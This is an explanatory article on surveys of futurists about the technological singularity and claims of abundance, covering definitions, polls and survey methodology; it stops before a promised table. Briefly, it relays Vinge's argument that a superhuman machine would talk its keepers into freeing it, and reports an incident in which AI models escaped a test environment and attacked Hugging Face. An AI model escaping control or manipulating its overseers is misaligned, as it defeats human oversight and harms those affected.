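# Surveys of Futurists on the Technological Singularity and the Claim That They Foresee Abundance

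## The claim, its terms and what evidence it would need

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast or too deep to predict or control, usually because machines more intelligent than people are driving it. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) made the term well known, and Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* brought it to a mass readership. People who write about the singularity often claim that futurists expect it to happen and that most futurists expect it to bring abundance, meaning goods and services so cheap and plentiful that material want largely ends. In this usage, a futurist is anyone who publicly or professionally studies possible futures, including think-tank analysts, corporate strategists, novelists and bloggers.

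A typical version of the claim appeared in 2017 on SingularityHub, the online magazine of Singularity University, an institute that Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis set up in 2009. The writer said that the end of the world as we know it was near and that this was a good thing, "according to many of the futurists". The article named only a few of them, and one, the podcaster Nikola Danaylov, was unsure. A handful of names is enough to support "many", but to support "most", somebody has to decide who counts as a futurist, ask a fair share of them the same question, and count the answers. They would first have to specify what they mean by "singularity", which has at least three meanings.

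### Three meanings of one word

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he called the first one the last invention people would ever need to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His claim describes a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, and doesn't address whether anyone can predict what would follow the explosion.

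Vinge, who quoted Good at length, cared most about what people could foresee. He wrote his paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, and he defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared the change to evolution, saying the new regime would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals. He did not think computers had to be the cause, and he listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

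Kurzweil dates the singularity by extrapolating exponential trends. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that technologies such as computing improve exponentially, and that when one technology stalls another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. He estimated that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain by around 2020, and a billion times the power of all human brains combined by 2045. He used such trends to forecast human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity, when people merge with their machines, for 2045. He repeated both dates in a sequel in 2024. The mathematician John von Neumann had expressed a similar idea in the 1950s, when he spoke of accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history, though Vinge believed von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds.

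These ideas overlap, and many people hold all three, but they can conflict. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that they are incompatible in places, because Kurzweil extends his trend lines unchanged past the arrival of superhuman AI, where Good would expect a sudden jump and Vinge would expect no trend line to be usable. Reporters also confuse them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described Kurzweil's version as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. That is closer to Vinge's view than to Kurzweil's smooth curves, although Kurzweil is partly responsible for the confusion because he has also written of a "rupture in the fabric of human history".

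These differences in meaning affect what a survey can measure. A futurist might expect computing to keep getting cheaper at a steady exponential rate, machines to match people around 2029, and people to merge with them by 2045, all without a sudden break. She expects a singularity in Kurzweil's sense, but not in Good's and probably not in Vinge's. If the questionnaire doesn't define the word, a pollster can't tell which sense her "yes" refers to, and the total number of "yes" answers doesn't measure belief in any one of them.

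Pollsters can avoid the problem by asking about a threshold instead of using the word "singularity". The two common thresholds are high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning roughly machines that can do human work at least as well as people, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The exact wording varies by survey. Such questions are clearer, but a date for HLMI is not a date for a singularity, because machines could reach the human level and then improve slowly, or improve quickly in ways that people follow without much trouble.

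### Predicting abundance beyond the limit of prediction

Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point at which all our models must be discarded. That would include the model in which better technology leads to cheaper goods. A person who consistently holds this view should answer "I don't know" when a pollster asks whether life after the singularity will be rich or poor.

One might reasonably expect a superintelligence to solve the problem of material want without knowing what it will invent, but only by assuming that the machines, or the people who own them, are trying to provide plenty for everybody. Similarly, someone playing a chess grandmaster cannot predict her moves but can be very confident that she will win, because everyone knows she is trying to. Good included the assumption about abundance only in a subordinate clause about docility.

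Vinge argued that neither physical confinement nor built-in rules would keep a superhuman machine under control. He expected that a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He wrote that the post-human era could be "pretty bad", with physical extinction as one possibility and perhaps not the scariest. He did allow that people still had some freedom to set the initial conditions, and he had hopes for a gentler path in which humans and computers improve as teams.

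Vernor Vinge, who did most to establish the term "singularity", described abundance in two futures where the singularity does not happen. If technology advanced without superhuman intelligence, he expected "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". If computer hardware levelled off before superhuman intelligence emerged, he thought people would probably see the result as "a golden age", though it would also be an end of progress. His paper is therefore poor support for the popular claim that the singularity brings abundance.

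### Where the promise of abundance comes from

The promise of abundance comes much more from Kurzweil. *The Singularity Is Near* predicts overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Genetics would let doctors cure cancer and heart disease and hold off ageing. Nanotechnology would let people build things molecule by molecule, so the price of physical goods would start to fall every year, as the price of software does. Tiny robots would supply energy, fight infection and replace organs. Kurzweil admitted that all of these could go wrong, through engineered viruses or machines out of control, and he recommended defensive technologies and some limited moratoriums. But the book focuses mostly on the gains, and a reader could reasonably conclude that the singularity and the end of scarcity are the same event.

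Diamandis and the journalist Steven Kotler made the economic half of the case in their 2012 book *Abundance*. They argued that fast-improving technologies, with help from small-scale inventors, wealthy philanthropists and billions of newly connected people, could meet everyone's basic needs, chiefly water, food, energy, schooling and health care, within about a generation. None of this requires a superintelligent machine, so a futurist could accept the whole book without expecting a singularity in Good's sense, or vice versa.

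People still promise that AI will bring abundance. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, responded to the latest announcements in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He named Diamandis and Elon Musk as the people who keep insisting that an "age of abundance" follows naturally from AI. Marcus himself thought superintelligence might or might not help to lower prices.

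The list is short, and the people on it are not independent of each other. Kurzweil and Diamandis founded the institute whose magazine reported what "many of the futurists" think. Agreement among five people in one circle is weaker evidence for a prediction than agreement among five strangers who reached it separately, though these ties are not evidence against the forecast itself.

### The announcements of 2026

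In 2026 several heads of technology firms declared that the singularity had already begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collected their statements. Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and he wrote much the same on X in July. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the *Relentless* podcast that month that "we are now, like, in the singularity". In August Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered it on January 1. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings that the year had brought convincing evidence "that it has now begun" (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, was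 more careful and put humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

These claims are less of a consensus than they appear, because each is based on something different. Stripe's founders admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". They pointed to a break in business trends, above all a sharp rise in the founding of new firms. The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* reports that they also told investors the world was becoming harder to predict. Kahn reports a real increase in business activity, with new sign-ups to Stripe rising 50% in a year and incorporations through its Atlas service more than doubling. But a rise in start-ups is very different from Good's ultraintelligent machine. Clark was referring to the pace of science. He described a loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology,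 and better technology makes for better AI. That is close to Good's mechanism, though it does not require the machine to surpass every person at everything.

Altman's meaning is less clear. His June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", described a transformation so gradual that people get used to each new capability. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that any further advance can then count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. Quiroz-Gutierrez also interviewed a doubter, Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, about the incident that had set off part of the July talk, in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Jackson applied a stricter standard, under which a singularity would need AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. These models had been pursuing a task that people gave them, until OpenAI shut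 them down.

Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the term. He then went through the existing definitions (growth beyond human control, the merging of people with computers, the loss of any ability to foresee the future, Good's machine) and found that the world did not yet meet any of them. Some of his points are debatable, and Clark at least gave some account of what he meant. But the complaint about definitions mostly holds, and a badly worded questionnaire has the same problem.

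These are all statements by individuals. Nobody sampled them from a list of futurists or recorded the views of those who had nothing quotable to say. Articles that compile predictions and announce what "experts" think have the same problem. Most of the speakers run or helped to found companies that sell AI, and Stripe's founders told investors that the singularity seemed to be good for business. The speakers also claimed less than the headlines suggest. Altman called what is coming "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world", which predicts a good outcome but leaves open whether it will end material want. Clark expressed hope but also warned about biological and cyber weapons and about systems that act too fast for people to supervise.

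### Four claims in one

"Most futurists expect the singularity to bring abundance" contains four separate claims: that futurists expect a singularity, that they expect it to be good, that they expect it to bring abundance, and that they agree with one another, so that we can speak of what "futurists" think. The third claim is narrower than the second, because a future could be good on balance without ending want, or could end want and be bad in other ways (a comfortable population might have no say over its own affairs, for example).

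Each part of the claim needs its own evidence, and majorities on separate questions do not add up to a majority for the whole. Suppose 60% of futurists expect a singularity and 60% expect the long-run effects of AI to be good. As few as 20% could hold both views. If 60% also expect abundance, there might be nobody who holds all three. Real opinions are more closely related than that, but to find out how many people hold all three views, researchers would have to ask the same people all the questions and report how the answers combine. They could not work it out from a result about dates in one survey and a result about optimism in another.

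"Abundance" also needs to be broken into parts, because the word is too vague to ask about. The easiest part to ask about is output, meaning the size of the economy per person in a given year. Asianet Newsable reports that Clark's lecture included an extreme scenario, modelled by Anthropic's economists, in which US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is a gain of 43%, or about 9% a year, far above recent American growth. Even then, the country would still have prices, wages and poor people, so a forecast of very high output falls well short of a forecast of abundance.

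Higher output would not necessarily lower every price. Software and medical advice might become almost free while land in a good location becomes more expensive. Researchers can ask about health directly, through life expectancy or the defeat of particular diseases, and a respondent may be optimistic about health but pessimistic about everything else. Distribution determines whether high output ends poverty, since the same total can support general comfort or a few vast fortunes. Satisfaction with life, which people can report on a scale, need not rise with income. A futurist who expects high output and very unequal shares does not expect abundance as defined above, but researchers who asked only one question, about economic growth, would count that futurist as an optimist.

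### How to read the answers

Surveys about the future usually report a median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted in order. Say five futurists give 2035, 2040, 2045, 2100 and "never" as the year of the singularity. The median is 2045. (An average is impossible, because "never" is not a number.) If the pollster drops the "never", the median falls to between 2040 and 2045, so it matters how a survey counts people who reject the premise. The median also doesn't show how much people disagree, since five answers between 2044 and 2046 could have the same median of 2045. The claim that futurists agree therefore has to be judged by the spread of their answers.

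When a survey asks for probabilities, as some do, the word "expect" can mislead. If every respondent gives a good outcome a 55% chance, a journalist could truthfully write that 100% of the experts surveyed expect a good outcome, in the sense of thinking it more likely than not, even though each of them also sees a 45% chance of something else.

Many of the relevant questions are about conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely something is if something else happens first. An example is "If machines reach the human level, how likely is it that the effects are good?" A respondent may answer 80% but also think there is only a 25% chance that machines reach that level this century. Her probability that they reach it this century and the effects are good is then 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. Quoting only the 80% would make her look like an enthusiast and hide her doubt that machines will get there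 this century. This happens easily because people tend to leave out the condition when they shorten a result to fit a headline.

The remaining questions are about who answered. A sampling frame is the list from which a pollster draws the people to ask, such as the members of a society, the authors at a conference or the subscribers to a newsletter. The results can represent only the people on that list. If the list is the readership of a transhumanist magazine, even a careful questionnaire will collect only those readers' opinions. Selection bias is the error that arises when the people who are asked, or who answer, differ in their views from the group they are supposed to represent. It can arise from the choice of list, and again when only some of the people on the list reply.

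The second stage, in which futurists decide whether to reply, can badly distort a survey even if the list of futurists is perfect. Suppose a pollster writes to all 1,000 people on such a list, 30% of whom expect abundance. If 40% of those who expect abundance reply because they like the subject, but only 10% of the others do, the pollster receives 120 replies from the first group and 70 from the second. About 63% of respondents then expect abundance, compared with 30% of the full list.

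- Of the 300 who expect abundance, 120 reply.
- Of the 700 who do not, 70 reply.
- The pollster has 190 replies, and 120 of them, or 63%, expect abundance.

A minority of three in ten has become a majority of nearly two in three, even though the pollster was honest, the list was complete and the answers were truthful. The distortion comes from the ratio between the two reply rates, which here is four to one. The odds among those who reply are the true odds times that ratio, so 3 to 7 becomes 12 to 7. If enthusiasts were only twice as likely to reply as everyone else, a true minority of 46% would still appear as a majority of 63%.

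More replies would not remove the bias. If the pollster surveyed 100,000 futurists and each group replied at the same rate as before, 19,000 would answer and the result would still be 63%. The usual margin of error would not reveal the problem either. For 190 replies it is about 7 points either way, which suggests a true figure between 56% and 70%, when the actual figure is 30%. That margin covers only chance variation in sampling and assumes that enthusiasts and sceptics are equally likely to answer. A pollster can check for bias by following up with a sample of the people who did not reply, or by comparing early answers with late ones. Without such a check, a low response rate leaves both the size and the direction of the bias unknown, since worried people may be just as keen to answer as hopeful ones.

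A survey that could test the whole claim would need to define the singularity, ask separately about the parts of abundance, keep the same respondents throughout, and publish how many people declined. It would also need a list of futurists compiled without regard to their views on AI. This is probably the hardest requirement to meet, because anyone can call themselves a futurist and there is no register. Professional associations have membership rolls, but these leave out most of the entrepreneurs and authors whom magazine writers mean when they report what futurists think.

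## Polls of transhumanists and singularity enthusiasts

Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. They should be the futurists most likely to expect a singularity followed by abundance. Several people have polled transhumanists and their sympathisers, mostly online and informally, and the answers are more divided than the movement's reputation suggests. One of the lowest figures results from a quirk of polling software.

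### The 2009 reader poll

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) is a think tank whose contributors were mostly sympathetic to transhumanism, though some of its fellows rejected the label. In September 2009, in *On Being a Skeptical Transhumanist* (2009), Mike Treder asked the institute's readers which bold predictions on a list they agreed with. Four days later, with the poll still open, he reported early results in *Promoting Principles, Not Predictions* (2009). Only 6% seemed to agree that "a technological singularity is certain to occur before the middle of this century", and fewer than one in ten seemed to agree that "emerging technologies will produce a post-scarcity economy within 50 years". Treder welcomed this as a healthy level of scepticism, because anyone who followed the popular transhumanist blogs might think that everybody was convinced of these things.

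Then a reader, Andrew Sisk, suggested that Treder had misread his own poll, and Treder added a correction at the top of the article. Readers could tick several statements, and the software showed each statement's share of all the ticks, not the share of readers who had ticked it. For example, if 100 people tick five statements each and 30 of them tick the one about the singularity, the true level of agreement is 30%, but the software divides 30 by the 500 total ticks and displays 6%.

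Multiplying a statement's displayed percentage by the average number of ticks per person gives the share of people who agreed with it. If IEET's readers ticked two statements each, 12% of them agreed about the singularity, and if they ticked nine each, 54% did. A majority would have required an average of more than eight ticks per reader, which seems unlikely for a list of such bold claims, but the published figure is consistent with anything from a small fringe to a large minority. The ranking of the statements is still valid because the software divided every count by the same total. More readers believed that the first person to live a thousand years had already been born (about 10% of ticks) than believed that the singularity was certain or believed in a post-scarcity economy.

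The word "certain" causes a separate problem. A reader who gave the singularity an 80% chance of arriving before 2050 should have left the box empty, and would then have looked like a sceptic. Treder acknowledged that he and his colleagues had deliberately phrased many of the statements to stress certainty, because they heard too much of it in transhumanist discussions. The wording is a fair test of how many readers are dogmatic but a poor measure of how many expect a singularity. It also makes the singularity statement harder to compare with the post-scarcity statement, which said only that technologies "will" produce such an economy.

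A month earlier, KDnuggets, a news site for data miners, had polled its readers with milder wording. In its *Singularity* (2009), 63 people, or 44% of voters, chose an answer saying that machines will become smarter than humans but that a worldwide ban on AI research is impossible. Data miners are unlikely to believe in superhuman machines several times more often than readers of a transhumanist-leaning website, so the wording and the software probably explain much of the gap.

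### Optimism about technology in general

IEET's other polls from these years found plenty of optimism, but about outcomes short of a singularity. *Can you see ahead 90 years?* (Treder, July 2009) asked readers what the world would look like at the end of the century and let them choose several answers. According to IEET's *Who, us worry?* (2009), readers picked every positive or neutral option more often than any negative one. The software problem would not affect this result, because it is a ranking.

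The next spring IEET offered its readers four scenarios for the following 15 or 20 years, which combined a fast or slow pace of technology with strong or weak opposition to transhumanism. *Tech Pace Fast, Opposition Uncertain* (2010) reports that an "overwhelming majority" expected the pace to stay fast, while readers split over the strength of the opposition. Someone who expected phones and gene sequencing to keep improving as they had in the 2000s would have chosen a fast scenario, as would someone who expected Good's ultraintelligent machine by 2025, so the majority can't be counted as support for the singularity.

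In a July 2010 reader poll by IEET (2010), more than half expected to be alive in 2100, and 40% chose "radical life extension measures" as the reason. Longer life is one part of abundance, and perhaps the part transhumanists care about most, but people could live much longer and still face material scarcity.

### What supporters of the singularity believe

The highest figure for belief in a singularity comes from a questionnaire that the Terasem Movement, a transhumanist organisation, paid for in July 2012. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, reported that 818 people answered in just over a week. Asked what they predicted for the next 50 to 100 years, 56.5% chose "accelerating progress, then Singularity". Another 25.8% expected humans to progress slowly, 14.3% expected expansion through the solar system or the galaxy, and 3.7% expected extinction.

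A majority of these respondents expected a singularity, whatever they took the word to mean. The low figure for extinction is harder to interpret because the answer options overlapped. Someone who expected a singularity that would kill everyone, or one that would send people to the stars, had to choose one part of that forecast. No option mentioned abundance. The closest question was about what respondents considered very important in a future world, where 61.6% chose more personal freedom, 20.5% less work and 13.5% more luxury. These answers are wishes rather than forecasts, and someone who expects abundance may see no need to wish for it.

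Pellissier disclosed where his respondents came from. David Orban told his thousands of followers on Facebook, Twitter and Google+ about the survey, Alex Lightman told his 5,000 Facebook friends and 3,500 subscribers, and an online magazine ran it as its feature article. These details aren't enough to calculate a response rate. Another editor, Amara Angelica, declined to link to the survey because of concerns about privacy and its methodology. Nine in ten respondents were male, and more than half were under 30.

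A year later, James Hughes of the IEET asked directly about "singularitarianism", roughly the belief that a singularity is coming and matters a great deal. According to the IEET, more than 400 people responded. *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* (Hughes, 2013) reports that almost half supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, a quarter supported only transhumanism, and a third supported neither. Among the transhumanists, a third were hostile or indifferent to singularitarianism. Hughes says many transhumanists dismiss it as a religious belief, a "TechnoRapture" with little connection to how AI is developing.

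The other two thirds of transhumanists were less united behind the singularity than their number suggests. The belief that best distinguished singularitarians in the survey was that new technologies would bring "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change" by 2050, yet only 52% of them held it, compared with 31% of everyone else. Combined with the share of respondents who supported singularitarianism, this means that only about a quarter of all respondents both called themselves supporters and expected an abrupt change by 2050. Hughes concluded that it wasn't clear what the supporters meant by the singularity.

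Part of the trouble may be the wording of his statement. "Cataclysmic" suggests a disaster, so an optimistic singularitarian could reasonably have disagreed, as could one who followed Kurzweil's smooth curves or expected the singularity in 2070. But if half of the singularity's own supporters don't connect the word "singularity" with abrupt change by mid-century, it is a weak basis for saying what "futurists expect".

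Support for singularitarianism did not imply optimism either. Hughes pointed out that some singularitarians were apocalyptic, believing that every singularity except their preferred one would be a disaster. He also described people who believed that a greater-than-human intelligence would suddenly solve all of humanity's problems, which is close to the popular claim about abundance. He remarked that they "may be a minority of singularitarians", but this was his impression and he had no count to support it. Hughes also took part in the argument as a "technoprogressive", someone who wants rapid technological change along with democratic control and a fair division of the gains. He accused libertarians such as Diamandis of treating inequality as something the singularity would take care of.

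Nearly half of his respondents identified as technoprogressive. According to IEET, 63% of them supported singularitarianism, and 75% agreed that human progress is limitless "through science and reason". They worried about who would benefit. In a follow-up survey, *What Do Technoprogressives Believe in 2017?*, Hughes (2017) selected the fourteen statements that best identified a technoprogressive. One is that automation will reduce the share of people with paid work worldwide, and another is that the concentration of wealth at the top is a great social concern. None of the fourteen mentions a singularity or the end of scarcity. People who hold these views may well expect enormous output, but they think politics will determine whether it ends poverty.

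### Klein's poll of friends

In 2007, the futurist Bruce Klein asked "When will AI surpass human-level intelligence?", avoiding the word "singularity". AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, reports in *Klein AGI Survey* that he received 888 responses from "friends", but did not specify who they were. Roughly half gave a date before 2050.

These friends were probably keener on AI than most people. In a footnote to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a later poll of experts, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom call Klein's survey informal and note that he then worked with Novamente, a company trying to build general AI, and the Singularity Institute, a group that studied superhuman AI and its risks. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* labels the participants "Futurism?" and warns that several of the surveys it lists probably include too many people who are especially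 optimistic about reaching human-level AI soon.

It is surprising that the other half, hundreds of people in the circle of a man who worked on superhuman AI, did not give a date before 2050. Klein's question also did not cover whether a singularity or abundance would follow.

### The Transpolitica surveys

David Wood compiled two surveys for Transpolitica, a project that promotes technoprogressive politics, and was more interested in people's reasons than in how many gave each answer. The first, *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*, defines AGI as an autonomous computer system that matches or surpasses people at observing, predicting, planning, experimenting and learning, in every domain that interests humans. The system must also be at least as good as people at working out how to improve itself. This condition brings the definition close to Good's machine, although Wood assumed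 nothing about how fast the system would improve.

Wood wanted a Delphi survey, in which participants answer in rounds and may change their minds after reading what others wrote. He did not want to measure the weight of public or even expert opinion, and he headed one part of the introduction "*Not* an opinion poll". He published the questions, invited anyone with good insights to reply, and added selected comments to the page every few weeks. Earlier participants could then revise their answers, and Wood could add or drop questions, until a further round seemed to bring little new.

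This is a sensible way to improve an argument, but it makes the answers nearly useless for counting how many people held each view. Transpolitica chose comments for their quality, so it could include one person's well-expressed view and omit a view that many people had expressed badly. Participants who had read each other's reasons were also no longer independent. If they had converged, it might have been because one side had the better case or because people drifted towards the most confident writer.

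Wood's survey drew on interim findings from a larger study of AGI by the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers. Wood also planned to pass the survey's results back to the project, so the survey and the study are not independent.

Wood's organisation, Transpolitica, had campaigned for an "Abundance Manifesto", but under the heading "Catastrophic or Beneficial?" it asked only for the probability that an incident involving AI would rapidly kill at least a billion people within ten years of AGI's creation. Tony Czarnecki wrote that an AGI which escaped human control without having absorbed human values would almost certainly lead to extinction. Tim Pendry called the prospect of a billion deaths in ten years "excessively alarmist and even hysterical", though he thought it foolish to say there was no risk. Brian Hunter doubted that anyone could put a percentage on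 something so intangible.

Wood asked what economic planners should worry about and suggested abundance as a possible topic. José Cordeiro made the popular claim without qualification: "we are moving into a world of abundance thanks to AGI." Almost everyone else raised problems. Terry Raby listed "coping with abundance" among them. Raphael Royo-Reece wanted planners to prepare for unprecedented productivity and unemployment at the same time, with a levy on AI to support people who lost their jobs. Another participant, Vid, thought the change would come so quickly that mass unrest was inevitable. Most of these people seem to accept that AGI would produce a great deal, but they disagree about whether ordinary people would be able to buy any of it.

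The second survey, Transpolitica's *Anticipating AI-30* (2023), opened in September and covered AI systems in 2030, which Wood did not assume would be fully general. He planned to send the conclusions to participants in the British government's AI Safety Summit that November. One of his questions was when a superintelligent AI would wholeheartedly help humanity, and one of the possible answers was that superintelligence automatically brings benevolence. Pendry replied that unless people could keep AI at the level of a dog or a sheep, what finally emerged would be unknowable. Vinge took much the same view in 1993. Czarnecki, who had warned of extinction in the first survey, now wrote of "unimaginable abundance", but only if nations trusted a new planetary organisation with real executive powers.

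### What a poll of readers can show

In April 2011, IEET and the magazine *New Scientist* simultaneously ran identical polls asking which technology would have the biggest impact on human life in the next 30 years. IEET (2011) reported that the two sets of readers preferred different answers. Because the question was the same, the difference must have come from the respondents.

Marcy Darnovsky, a critic of transhumanism, made the same point less gently in *Immortality in Our Lifetime? Selection Bias and Collective Delusion* (2011). She discussed an IEET poll in which 68% of readers under 35 thought they would live for centuries, return from cryonic freezing or have their minds uploaded to a computer. The charge of selection bias is right if anyone takes the 68% as a fact about young people, or even about young futurists. Some people do read such figures that way. One commenter on Pellissier's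 article welcomed the Terasem results as "a very powerful expert consensus", although most respondents had followed a link from a friend or a magazine.

These polls are better evidence of disagreement than of agreement. If a third of the transhumanists who answered Hughes were cool towards singularitarianism, then transhumanists are not unanimous, however unrepresentative the sample was. If enthusiasts are this divided, other futurists are plausibly even more doubtful, but this inference assumes that the people who answered were at least as keen as those who didn't. That may not hold, because sceptics also read the IEET's website and like to voice their doubts there.

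Treder was the only one of these pollsters to ask the same readers about a singularity and a post-scarcity economy as separate predictions. The number who ticked both would have come close to testing the popular claim that futurists foresee abundance, at least for that audience. His article does not give that number, and its percentages are shares of all ticks, not of readers.

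## Surveys of professional futurists: Ipsos and the Atlantic Council

The transhumanist polls mostly reached people already interested in the singularity. Professional futurists study the future, usually for a government, company or think tank, and superhuman machines are only one of their subjects. In 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked 126 futurists general questions about life and society. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that works on international affairs, asked 447 strategists and foresight practitioners in late 2025 what they expected the world to be like in 2036.

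### What foresight practitioners do

Professional futurists usually call their work foresight or futures studies. In *Using the Future* (2025), the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies defines futures studies as the systematic exploration of "possible, probable, and preferred futures" and of the myths and worldviews beneath them. According to Kristóf's *Development tendencies and turning points of futures studies*, the field became widely accepted as an academic discipline in the 1960s.

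A common method is to write scenarios. The practitioner picks two important uncertainties, crosses them in a two-by-two grid, and writes a story for each of the four combinations. For example, a port authority planning a new terminal might choose trade growth (fast or slow) and sea-level rise (large or small). It would then ask whether the terminal would be worth building in each of the four worlds, without deciding which one is most likely. The IEET's 2010 reader poll used the same kind of grid.

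In his introduction to *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Peter Engelke states the discipline's principle that nobody can predict the future and that people should prepare for several possible futures. The previous edition, *Global Foresight 2025* (2025), contains scenarios written as if from 2035. In one, China has replaced the United States as the leading power. In another, climate change has displaced an estimated 150 million people, and AI appears mainly as a heavy user of electricity.

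Public advocates of the singularity argue for a single future. Kurzweil, for example, gave his a date and defended it in several books. A foresight practitioner, by contrast, might include a singularity among four scenarios because a client should be ready for it, while thinking it the least likely of the four. Its appearance in a foresight report is therefore not evidence that the practitioners expect it. Finding out whether they do requires asking them for a forecast, which they are trained to be wary of giving.

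The two groups overlap. Ibon Zugasti, one of the futurists Ipsos quotes, is deputy director of the Millennium Project, and Transpolitica drew on that project's study of AGI.

### The Ipsos survey

Ipsos worked with the Dubai Future Foundation and the Global Futures Society, an organisation of futurists, scenario planners and foresight analysts. Ipsos invited the society's members and other futurists to answer questions it had already asked more than 52,000 people in 50 markets. *Portrait of a Futurist* (2025) compares the 126 futurists who replied with 50,237 adults from the earlier survey. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement or, in the last two rows, said they were optimistic.

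| Statement (shortened) | Futurists | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Only modern technology can help to solve future problems | 56% | 71% |
| I fear that technical progress is destroying our lives | 27% | 57% |
| Advances such as AI will create more jobs than they destroy | 49% | 48% |
| We will inevitably lose some privacy to new technology | 79% | 78% |
| Large differences in income and wealth are bad for society | 89% | 77% |
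| We are heading for environmental disaster unless we change quickly | 96% | 80% |
| It is too late to do anything about climate change | 16% | 34% |
| Optimistic about self and family, next 12 months | 84% | 67% |
| Optimistic about the world in general, next 12 months | 24% | 31% |

The futurists were much less afraid of technology than the public, but also less inclined to see it as the only way to solve problems. The word "only" makes the second result hard to interpret. Someone who thinks machines will make goods nearly free, and that governments will then have to distribute them, could reasonably disagree that only technology can help. So the 56% figure may understate the futurists' faith in technology. It also can't show that they expect technology to end scarcity, because someone can think we need better batteries and vaccines without expecting that.

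None of the questions that Ipsos published mentions a singularity, AGI or machines more intelligent than people, though a few are somewhat related. Ipsos asked whether the world is changing too fast, and 56% of futurists agreed, compared with 83% of the public. But that question is about the present, and an enthusiast for the singularity might well say that the world is changing too slowly. On a question about AI and jobs, the futurists split almost evenly, as did the public. Even a clear majority would not have shown whether they expect abundance, since a believer in abundance may expect AI to destroy most jobs and be glad of it.

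Among the questions that come close to the topic, the one about lifespan is the most informative. Kurzweil's forecasts imply that many people alive now will live far beyond 100. Only 39% of the futurists expected to reach 100, about the same as the public (38%). The young readers in the IEET poll that Darnovsky criticised were far more hopeful. The futurists were probably older, which would explain some of the gap. Still, if a large majority of the futurists had expected the medical advances Kurzweil forecasts to arrive in time for them, more of them should have expected to reach 100.

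Ipsos also asked the futurists to describe in their own words the trends that will shape the future. Their answers fell into three groups: technology (especially AI), climate change, and geopolitical instability. Deborah Hayek, who works on forecasting for the insurer Manulife, came closest to Vinge when she said that the rate of change was "outpacing our ability to take action in all spheres of life". She was describing the present, though, and she included politics and the environment. Tanushree Kedia of the Royal College of Art expected nearly the opposite of abundance, with rising populations, "dwindling resources" and unbridled technology converging.

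The answers on inequality are indirectly relevant to abundance, since they express values and opinions about the present. Besides the 89% of futurists who thought large gaps in wealth were bad for society, 66% thought their country's economy was rigged for the rich and powerful. Only 15% put economic growth ahead of happiness and wellbeing, compared with 44% of the public. The answers suggest that many futurists would want to know who gets the output before calling a rich economy abundant.

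Ipsos describes futurists as happier and more optimistic than other people, but more pessimistic about the world as a whole. The claim about pessimism is based on figures of 24% for futurists and 31% for other people, which Ipsos itself lists among the results that show no statistical difference. With 126 respondents, the 24% has a margin of error of about 7 points. The question also covered only the next 12 months, so optimism or pessimism about 2025 doesn't show whether a futurist expects a beneficial singularity in, say, 2045.

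Ipsos says that some of the futurists have formal training and some do not, and that many do the work under another job title. Those it quotes include a recruitment manager at Dubai's electricity and water authority, a civil engineer, an adviser to New Zealand's maritime agency and a former futurist for McDonald's. Ipsos does not report how many people were invited, so the response rate is unknown. The comparison with the public is also weaker than it looks, because futurists are likely to be better educated and better paid than the average adult in the 50 markets. Education and income may explain some of the differences Ipsos found better than thinking about the future does.

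### What the Atlantic Council asked about AI

The Atlantic Council's survey asked for forecasts, including one about AGI. It ran from November 14 to December 5, 2025 (Atlantic Council, 2026), closing shortly before Musk and others began to announce that the singularity had arrived. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of the 447 respondents, who were citizens of 72 countries, expected the world to be worse off in ten years and 37% expected it to be better off. These shares add up to 100%, so none of the reported responses were that things would stay about the same.

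The Council has asked some of its questions every year. The earlier figures come from *Welcome to 2034* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2024), which had 288 respondents, and *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025), which had 357. A dash means the articles give no figure.

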